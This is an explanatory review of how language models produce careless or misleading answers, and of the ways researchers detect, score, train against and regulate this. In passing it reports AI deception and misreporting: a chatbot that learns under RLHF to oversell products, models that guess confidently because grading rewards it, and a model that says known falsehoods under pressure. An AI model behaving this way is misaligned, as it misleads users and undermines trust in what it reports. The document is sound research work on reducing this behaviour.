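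Semantic entropy might expose some omissions. Suppose six out of ten answers about ibuprofen mention the danger of taking it with warfarin. The six longer answers imply the four shorter ones, but not the reverse, so the method groups them separately and the entropy is 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues' method similarly separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service. But if all ten answers omit the warning, the entropy is 0. For longer texts, the method also generates its test questions from the claims in the answer, so none would cover a missing warning.

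### Checking claims one at a time

Another approach compares the answer with outside sources. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) are two prominent systems of this kind. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, the system retrieves evidence for each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. The basic score is simple:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims checked

Checking claims against outside sources can catch a misconception even if the model repeats it consistently, as long as a good source contradicts it. But this is expensive. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) reports that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

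The score also doesn't count what an answer leaves out. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes 20 claims, all supported, but omits the one warning that matters to the reader. It scores 100%. Another answer includes the warning among its 20 claims but gets the year of the drug's approval wrong, so it scores 95%. The checker therefore ranks the more dangerous answer higher.

Adding a measure of completeness helps only partly. If an expert lists 21 things the answer should contain, the answer without the warning covers 20 and scores 95%. It would get the same score if it had left out the year of approval instead. The checker needs a list of what a full answer contains, with the parts a reader can't safely do without marked.

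A checker can also miss an error if its search returns a page that repeats the mistake or makes a statement that only resembles the claim. Wachter and colleagues reproduce a notice in which Google warns that Gemini's double-check feature may report finding a similar statement when the page actually contradicts Gemini's answer.

To test a citation, the checker has to compare the claim with the cited page, not with whichever page supports it best. Otherwise a true claim with an irrelevant link would pass. The same comparison should catch an overgeneralisation, since "the drug reduced pain in adults under 50" doesn't imply that the drug reduces pain in everyone. But if the checker drops the age group when it splits the sentence, and checks only "the drug reduced pain", it loses the information it needs to detect the error.

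### True statements in a misleading order

Splitting an answer into claims also discards the relationships between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built the MontageLie benchmark to test this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had GPT-4o-mini break each of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a continuous story in the new order.

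In one example, Mike is violent towards a woman called Amy, who breaks up with him and later goes out with John. The altered version keeps every event but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts onto Amy. Reviewers of a sample of 200 altered stories agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of cases at every level of difficulty.

FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 on these stories, no better than chance. Three methods that check whole sentences scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Giving a model the full source and the full story worked better, but even the best of these judges, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.64. It did worse on subtler distortions, scoring 0.69 on heavily shuffled stories but 0.59 on those with only a few events out of place.

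A story told in sequence implies that things happened in that order, so the altered stories are not entirely true. A checker that extracted "the outing came before the violence" as a claim could reject it. Zheng and colleagues propose roughly this with DoveScore, which checks both events and their order. They report that it beats existing claim-based and sentence-based methods by over 8%, but the best of those scored 0.57, so DoveScore is still a weak detector. An answer can also mislead through emphasis or selection, which checking the order of events wouldn't catch.

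### Looking for what is missing

Some detectors do target omission, including several developed for news. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) retrieves other reports from the same period and states the fact that an article seems to have left out. In its example, an article about a protest omits that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. Stating the missing fact gives readers something to check, unlike a bare "misleading" label.

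*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full stories behind them. Its benchmark includes only previews that readers can't interpret properly without answers to questions such as "Why did this happen?", and excludes simple announcements of dates or places. This is a sensible way to separate important omissions from ordinary ones.

An omission alone doesn't show that a text is misleading. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identified eight types of omission in news and found that their frequency differed between real news and misinformation. Misinformation more often left out comparative data and the views of some of those affected. It less often left out who was responsible or how serious the risks were, presumably because blame and alarm are part of its appeal. A detector that learned these patterns from misinformation might work poorly on chatbot text, which isn't written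 to promote a particular story and may well leave out the risks.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) comes closer to careless speech because it tests text that models have produced. Several models discuss a news article. An AI judge then receives the article's atomic facts and the subset that survived the discussion, and decides whether the subset would give a reader a significantly incorrect understanding of the event. The paper points out that even when many facts survive, they can mislead if caveats, conditions or counterevidence are lost.

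All four methods rely on a fuller account of the same events. They could probably be adapted to summaries of research papers, because the paper itself is the fuller account. Adapting them to open questions to a chatbot is much harder, because someone first has to establish what a complete answer would include. A database of drug interactions would be enough for the warfarin example, but historians might disagree about what is essential in an answer about the causes of a war.

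### Reading the model's internal signals

Probes can also run while a model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues built one that gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers in one of the model's later layers at that token, w and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens. The calculation adds almost no computation to what the model needs to produce the answer.

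They also tried a stronger version that makes small adjustments to the model itself. For Llama-3.3-70B, the table shows the percentage of invented details each method caught when set to flag 10% of the correct ones.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71; 39% | 0.87; 65% | 0.90; 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60; 26% | 0.87; 65% | 0.91; 71% |
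| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81; 55% | 0.95; 86% | 0.98; 95% |

The probes did much better than semantic entropy, especially on long answers, but a 10% false-alarm rate is high. If an answer contains 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, a probe that catches 70% of the inventions would flag seven of them and nine correct details. If a better model invents only two, the probe would flag one or two of them and about ten correct details, so roughly seven in eight flags would be false. The probe becomes less useful as errors become rarer, and readers who keep finding that flagged details are correct will probably start to ignore the flags.

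*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) shows how misleading a good AUROC can be. Its simple probe scored about 0.90 on one test set and 0.89 on another, but 88% of its flags were correct on the first and only 30% on the second.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports much higher scores on compressed models, at least 0.997 on the HaluEval-QA benchmark and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because that benchmark targets popular misconceptions, which checkers can't detect by comparing answers. But a probe can do well on a dataset partly by learning that dataset's quirks. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its scores on self-consistent errors usually fell, for example from 0.79 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B on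 science questions.

Obeso and colleagues' probes are also poorly suited to catching many subtle errors because they target invented details. The researchers acknowledge that many factual errors assert a false relationship between real things, which leaves no invented detail to flag. "The GDPR requires explicit consent" is one example, because the law and the concept of explicit consent both exist. The probes did transfer to maths problems, which suggests that they detect something broader than invented names. Even so, there is little reason to expect them to detect that a model has left out a warning.

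These studies all used open models because outside researchers can't normally read the activations of commercial ones. Researchers can still check a commercial model's text by running it through an open model and probing that model's activations. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they assessed another open model's answers. They did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model processing the text didn't know the facts.

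### Asking another model

The simplest checker to build is a second language model that judges the answer. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to prompt a strong model to assess an answer's accuracy, faithfulness and overall quality. Unlike a claim-based score, such a judge can consider the whole answer, and its prompt can include instructions to check for one-sidedness or missing context.

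An AI judge with web search can detect plain errors fairly well. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the examples for their probes. They tested it on 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted false details, and it found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The judge would probably miss more errors in an ordinary answer, because these errors were specific and the passages were based on an easily found source. The AI judge in *Machine Bullshit* agreed only weakly with human raters about paltering, which suggests that omissions are even harder to detect.

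A judge model without outside sources has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may share the mistakes of the model it checks. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, and the judge normally misses 20% of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the judge misses about two of the ten. If both models learned the same misconception in six of the ten cases, the judge accepts those six and about one of the other four. It then misses nearly seven errors, and a user who relied on the 20% rate would be far too confident in its verdicts.

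It is less clear how often this happens. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen kept giving the same wrong answer. This is good evidence against all models sharing most of their repeated errors, but it may understate how often a judge would miss one. Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger than the Qwen model and presumably knows more. Also, to miss an error, a judge only has to accept a wrong answer it is shown, which is easier than producing that answer unprompted 15 times.

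Using a different model seems to help. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) measures agreement across several models instead of within one, and finds that many combinations substantially outperform a single model. Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model, which raised the scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. For one small Qwen model, a much larger Llama model scored 0.874 by itself and 0.879 combined with the original probe. Most of the gain in that case probably came from the second model knowing more, and a more knowledgeable model isn't available when the model under test is already the most capable one.

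### Which methods can detect which deficiencies?

The table covers the seven deficiencies listed in the 2024 definition. Several entries, particularly those on one-sidedness and missing context, are inferred from how the methods work rather than from tests on chatbot answers.

| Deficiency | Comparing repeated answers | Checking claims against sources | Probe or AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy or invention | Only if the error varies | Yes, if a reliable source covers the claim | Often for invented details, less often for false relationships |
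| Unrepresentative sources | No, if every answer is one-sided | No, since each claim may have support | A judge might, with a list of the main positions |
| Incompleteness | Only if some answers include the missing point | No, without a list of what the answer needs | A judge might, with a fuller account to compare |
| No sign of uncertainty | Yes, by pairing high variation with unhedged wording | No | Partly, by pairing a probe's warning with unhedged wording |
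| No references | Not needed | A simple search for links or citations is enough | Not needed |
| References not based on the cited text | Only if the references vary | Yes, by finding and reading the cited text | Often for invented references, but a judge needs the text to assess real ones |
| Inaccurate summaries of sources | Only if the summaries vary | Yes for false claims, but weak on order and lost qualifiers | A judge can compare the summary with the source, but is weak on misleading order |

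## What reduces careless speech in training and in use?

Developers can change how tests score a model, what its training rewards, which material it answers from and how its answers look on the screen. Most of the evidence concerns false statements and missing signs of uncertainty, and very little concerns omissions or one-sided answers.

### Scoring with a stated threshold

Because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, what an error will cost. The examiner chooses a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

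q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. At t = 0 there is no penalty for errors, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

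The American SAT used to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the prompt, and they want this done in the benchmarks developers already compete on, such as the coding test SWE-bench, instead of in separate hallucination tests. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often abstains does best when the penalty is high, and one that often guesses does best when it is low. If it is stated, the same model can do best under any penalty by guessing only when it is confident enough to justify the risk.

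In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier models with the SimpleQA questions. They gave partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. The table shows average scores when an error loses 1 point, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% confident. The last column adds the consistency check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ.

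| Model | Rules not stated | Rules stated | Rules stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rules raised every model's score without retraining. The consistency check raised scores further at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Ranking developers by these scores, rather than by plain accuracy, would remove their reason to leave the check out.

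The models were still badly overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" all 4,326 times.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that the right one depends on the stakes. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Their three grades also do not cover a hedged answer such as "probably 1998, but check".

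Threshold scoring leaves a larger gap for careless speech because it doesn't penalise omissions. The shop owner's reply about consent would earn the full point at any threshold.

### Has anyone adopted it?

No major benchmark seems to have adopted stated thresholds as of October 2026, but penalties for errors have spread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and they cite Kalai and colleagues as a reason for its design. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their index is simple:

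index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't give a confidence threshold. An error cancels out one correct answer, so the implied threshold is 50%.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. This works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and an index score of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but ranked first, with a score of 4.8, because it declined to answer more often. Jackson and colleagues note the awkward result that a model that never answered would have come fourth.

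Artificial Analysis now counts the test towards its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 4.3 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on the test's questions and 5% to "non-hallucination". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the same weights in his breakdown of version 5.0.

Accuracy counts for twice as much as non-hallucination, but wild guessing still lowers the total score. Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 answers and would guess one in ten of the others correctly. Suppose also that non-hallucination is one minus the hallucination rate as defined by Jackson and colleagues. If the model abstains on the 60 questions it can't answer, it scores 4 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 out of 5 for non-hallucination. If it guesses on all 60, it scores 4.6 and 0.

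Some models now abstain much more. Artificial Analysis's page *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. The questions are from a later version of the test than the one GPT-5 took, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. A low rate may also just mean that the model declines many questions.

Anthropic reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong and a net score of 33.

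Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score. On accuracy alone, Mythos 5.1 would have looked like an improvement. OpenAI's guidance, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't assign numerical values to these outcomes.

Plain grading remains common. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K all give no credit for abstaining. These four benchmarks date from 2019 to 2021, so they provide little evidence about the benchmarks developers compete on now. Humanity's Last Exam is a better example. Kalai and colleagues list it as giving no credit for "I don't know", and it makes up 10% of version 4.3 of the same Intelligence Index.

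### Training a model to abstain

New scoring rules help only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that it can't, because it has no internal access to truth. On this view, "I don't know" is one more phrase the model learns to produce in certain contexts, and better benchmarks can only slightly change when it does so.

He, He and colleagues (2026) report the best test of this so far in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained open Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on questions that stated a threshold, with a reward based on Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but their model hallucinated at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt gave.

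He et al. trace the failure to how the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scales rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The method subtracts this average from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the rewards are 1 and −1. With a 9-point penalty, they are 1 and −9. After scaling, a right answer gets about +0.58 and a wrong one about −1.73 in both cases, so raising the penalty makes no difference.

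Without the division, the wrong answers get −1.5 in the first case and −7.5 in the second. He et al. therefore removed the division. They also shrank all the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1 and a few questions could otherwise outweigh the rest. Shrinking every reward at a given threshold by the same factor doesn't change when answering is worthwhile.

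The smaller model then roughly followed the threshold. When the stated threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, it declined 49% of questions instead of about 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Per 100 questions, that is about 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does serious harm, but not if the user can easily spot it. Even at the 0.9 threshold, the model's accuracy was well below the 90% specified in the prompt.

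Training for abstention doesn't seem to have made the models less capable. With the threshold at zero, meaning the model should answer every question, the larger model got 64.1% of them right, compared with 64.0% after ordinary right-or-wrong training.

On competition mathematics, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, so the model had some skill at choosing which questions to decline. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that abstention is only a verbal habit. But the results on a version of SimpleQA support that claim. The larger model's accuracy there fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The shortfall would have been 37.5 points if its accuracy had stayed at 8.3%, its score when it answered every question. The model gave fewer false answers because it declined more questions, but the answers it did give were hardly more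 reliable.

He et al. suggest that errors on SimpleQA mostly come from facts the model never learned, which leaves it little basis for choosing an answer. A model may detect a bad calculation more easily than a false memory. These models are fairly small, though, and larger ones may be better at detecting the limits of their knowledge.

A simpler option is to change the prompt instead of the model. *I-CALM* (2026) describes stating the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt, which anyone who uses a commercial chatbot could try. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that plain instructions to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The 10% figure is more informative than the elimination of hallucinations, because one of the paper's two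 tests contained only questions that called for abstention, and a program that declined every question would get a perfect score on it.

### Training a model to report doubts and errors

Abstention throws away information when a model has a reasonable guess. The alternative is to give the answer along with a confidence. He and colleagues compare their method with one by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to state a number c after each answer. Its reward is equivalent to:

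2yc − c²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it outputs 0.3, and loses 0.27 if it outputs 0.9. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward even when nobody has set a threshold. The reward also equals twice the total score from using c to decide whether to answer at every threshold t from 0 to 1, when a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

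The two methods performed about equally well overall, and with the larger model they had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions. Damani and colleagues' version gave its confidence only in steps of 0.1, which is probably fine for most readers. Stated confidence addresses the fourth deficiency in the 2024 definition, the lack of any sign of uncertainty, more directly than abstention does. It works only if readers get the number in a form they can use, and a long answer may need a separate number for each claim.

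Another approach trains a model to report faults in its answer after giving it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report on whether its answer had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and the report did not affect the reward for the answer, so hiding a fault earned no extra reward. When the answer contained a lie or left out its shortcomings, the model often admitted this in the report, and training improved this modestly.

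Confessions are better suited to catching something like bullshit than honest mistakes, because a model can confess to citing a source it knows it didn't read, but not to a misconception it believes. A confession also leaves the faulty answer in place, so someone has to read the confession to find the problem.

Honesty can also get worse between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

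### Rating answers after their consequences

In the shopping experiment, RLHF taught a chatbot to oversell because the customer gave a rating before receiving the product. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to after a simulated outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds one step to ordinary RLHF. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model then simulates the outcome, such as the television lacking the 8K resolution the customer needed. The evaluator then compares the conversation with another one and chooses the better one.

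An ordinary rating reflects what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The two quantities differ in whose picture of the world they use:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the simulator knows about the products

The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't change whether the television has 8K by anything it says. It can still influence which television the customer buys, so it earns a better rating by steering the customer to one that suits them.

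Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with a version of Llama-3-8b trained in one of the two ways. They measured the benefit of each decision on a scale where 1 means buying the cheapest product with the required feature, 0 means buying nothing, and −1 means buying a product without the feature.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
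| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers at first liked the honest chatbot almost as much as the other chatbot, and afterwards they liked it much more. The negligible initial difference matters for the trade-off between honesty and helpfulness, because a company might fear that candour would lower its ratings.

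The training also helped somewhat on other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the average score on hallucination tests, where higher is better, was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight simulation. The sycophancy rate fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

People tested the finished chatbots, but in the main experiments Llama-3.1-70B acted as both evaluator and simulator during training. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, since a product either has a feature or lacks it. To judge the reply about consent, a simulator would have to account for the fact that the shop owner could have relied on another legal basis. If it reproduced the common misconception, hindsight feedback would reward the bad answer.

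Even so, this is one of the few training methods that could penalise a misleading omission. An evaluator who learns that the recommended vacuum cleaner has no HEPA filter will mark the recommendation down, even if every sentence in it was true. The method would probably suit medical or financial advice, where someone could describe in advance the consequences of omitting a warning. It would do little for a one-sided summary of a philosophical debate, because there is no outcome to reveal to the evaluator.

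### Retrieval and citation

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, so it relies less on what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. It is well suited to rare facts such as birthdays, because one good page is enough to answer the question. It also gives readers sources to check.

A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search for the right thing. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

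A cited answer can also misstate its source. The search may return a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. Even with the right page, the model writes its answer by predicting likely words, so a familiar claim from its training can replace the page's claim. A false premise in the question can do the same, as in Bing's answer about Boris Johnson's indictment. Summarizing a page tends to remove qualifiers, such as the age group in a trial. When one sentence combines facts from two pages, each page may support half of it while neither supports the conclusion.

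Readers can't see any of these faults from a link at the end of a paragraph, because they have to find the relevant passage first. Quoting the supporting sentence from the source next to each claim would make checking much faster, but a selective quotation could still mislead because readers wouldn't see the rest of the source.

### Supplying the material yourself

In 2023, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell proposed a stricter form of grounding, in which scientists use language models as "zero-shot translators" and not as sources of knowledge. The model turns material the user already trusts into another form, without being given worked examples (hence "zero-shot"). A researcher might supply bullet points and ask for a paragraph, or supply data and ask for code to graph it.

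Under this proposal, the user has both the input and the output and can compare them. If the shop owner pastes in the article of the GDPR that lists the legal bases for processing data and asks for a plain-English version, she can count the bases in each. If the model answered from memory, she wouldn't know how many there should be. The proposal therefore helps with invented facts, missing references and omissions that a side-by-side comparison reveals.

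Giving a model the source text doesn't make it faithful to that text. Most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralised when summarising abstracts they had been given. The user still has to read the source, and someone who reads it carefully may not need the summary.

The proposal also makes the user responsible for completeness. If the shop owner pastes in only a web page about consent, a perfect translation will still leave out the other legal bases. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know which sources to trust, and for them this is close to advice not to ask. The proposal suits scientists and other professionals much better than it suits the general public, and the 2023 article was about protecting science.

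### Words of doubt

Fluent explanations make people overestimate a model's accuracy. A simple remedy is to make the wording match the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues rewrote explanations with phrases that expressed low, medium or high certainty, depending on the model's confidence. Readers' estimates then moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording has to follow a measurement of confidence, because a model that is only instructed to sound less certain will do so whether its answers are right or wrong.

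In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. They still relied on its wrong answers, but less than before. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant, so small differences in phrasing may matter.

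Hedging everything would cancel these gains. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and adds "this may be inaccurate" to every answer. Like the general notice on ChatGPT's website, the phrase doesn't help anyone find the wrong 10%, and regular users will learn to skip it. Vague hedging can also hide a refusal to commit where the evidence is clear. "Some experts believe that vaccines are safe" implies more doubt than the evidence justifies, and a reader could fairly call it careless.

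A useful hedge specifies what is uncertain and why. A reader who sees "I found the trial but not its results for people over 50" knows what to look up. None of the training methods above directly rewards that kind of detail.

### Warnings and highlighting

General warnings help a little. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning that improved detection didn't significantly lower people's accuracy ratings for genuine answers. But participants gave those ratings a minute after seeing the warning, and one that appears under every answer for months may not have the same effect.

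Other trials found a clearer drawback. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and numerical estimates. They compared several interventions, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't improve people's ability to both follow good advice and reject bad advice.

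Because most answers are right, a warning that makes users even slightly less willing to accept right answers can do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a warning leads users to reject 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. They avoid three errors but lose four or five correct answers. The warning is still worthwhile for drug doses, where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, but probably not for recipes.

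Highlighting should do better in principle because it shows readers which words to doubt. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested colour-coded highlighting of information that might be wrong. People spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made better decisions, while most other measures didn't change. This result is more encouraging than that of Bo and colleagues, which may be partly because shoppers can look up a doubtful product detail, while people solving a logic puzzle have to work out a doubtful step themselves.

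Highlighting also saves time if the detector is good. In the earlier example, the probe flagged about 16 of an answer's 100 names and dates, including seven of the ten invented ones. At two minutes per item, checking the flagged ones takes about half an hour, while checking all 100 takes more than three hours. If only two were invented, the reader would still spend over 20 minutes to find one or two errors, so highlighting is most useful where a single error has serious consequences.

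Highlighting can only mark words that are in the answer, so it can't show that the warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin is missing. To catch that omission, the chatbot would have to ask what other medicines the user takes, and the user would have to send one more message.

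## Should developers have a legal duty to make their models truthful?

Wachter and colleagues argue that developers should have a legal duty to make their models truthful, because careless speech does two kinds of harm. It immediately harms a reader who comes away with a false belief, like the shop owner who concludes that she always needs consent. It also harms society slowly, by making shared knowledge more uniform and less reliable.

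Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set aside libel, injury and financial loss because existing law already deals with those. The case for a new duty therefore depends heavily on the collective harm from careless speech, which is much harder to demonstrate.

### Do errors build up over time?

Suppose 70% of the texts about a disputed event give one account of it, and a model trained on them gives that account in 80% of its answers. If the next model is trained on equal parts of the original texts and the first model's answers, that account's share of the training text rises to 75%, and the minority account becomes rarer. Safety rules can have a similar effect. If a chatbot refuses to discuss violence against an ethnic group, its answers leave out that part of history.

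Wachter and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on experiments in which image models deteriorated when trained on a mixture of real images and their own output, and they expected the same for text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that a small language model also deteriorated over several generations when each was trained on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, which supports the worry about minority views. But the damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

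Real training data also accumulates, because old text stays on the web when new text appears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times larger after ten generations. If the data accumulates, the error after n generations is at most this multiple of the original:

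1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

This is good evidence that models don't have to get steadily worse. But it measures a model's average error, which could stay low while a particular misconception spread, so it doesn't settle the question about careless speech.

The evidence from public reference works is also incomplete. Wachter and colleagues describe how an American teenager wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by translating individual words from a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. Few people read the entries closely, so his mistakes survived. When ChatGPT answered in Scots in January 2024, it also treated the language as English with an accent. The two may be connected, but one answer can't show that the model learned this from Wikipedia.

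In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated how much new Wikipedia text was machine-written. Their detectors flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, at a setting that flagged 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality. The study did not measure how many false claims the machine-written text added or how long those claims lasted.

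Model errors could reach people who never used a chatbot, and Wachter and colleagues' clearest example comes from programming. Models sometimes repeatedly invent the same software package name, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. Code that uses the package can then spread through sites such as GitHub. However, the invented package is a fabrication rather than a subtle inaccuracy.

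The claim that chatbots are making public knowledge less reliable overall is still conjecture. To establish it, researchers would have to compare what people believe now with what they would have believed using other sources, some of which are worse than a chatbot. The risk is plausible enough to justify monitoring, but it supports a broad legal duty less strongly than direct evidence of harm would.

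### Truth duties in existing EU law

European law contains no general duty to tell the truth. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, which covers disputable and incorrect statements. Truth usually matters legally only when a statement infringes someone's rights, such as the right to reputation. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be protected from false content. Careless speech is therefore rarely unlawful in itself.

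Wachter and colleagues do find narrower duties, and consider whether each could extend to companies that provide language models.

| Field | Existing duty | Could it cover a model provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Describe goods accurately and don't mislead consumers | Plausible for tools that write advertisements, unlikely for general chatbots |
| Journalism | Provide accurate and reliable information | Only if the law treats the provider as a journalist or publisher |
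| Research | Respect evidence and report honestly | Perhaps for a company's research, less clearly for its products |
| Education | Teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way | Conceivable for teaching assistants |
| Archives and libraries | Keep accurate records and preserve cultural heritage | The most promising route to a general duty, in their view |

They find it easier to extend a duty of truthfulness to a system with one purpose. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does a job much like a clinician's, so similar standards make sense. They suggest that a general chatbot could accumulate duties because it answers questions in many regulated fields.

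The comparison with archives and libraries is a less convincing basis for a truth duty. An archive that preserves a propaganda leaflet has done its job if it records the leaflet's origin correctly, even though the leaflet is false. A library can stock books that contradict each other. These institutions are a good model for recording sources and representing several viewpoints, but they don't normally guarantee that what they hold is true.

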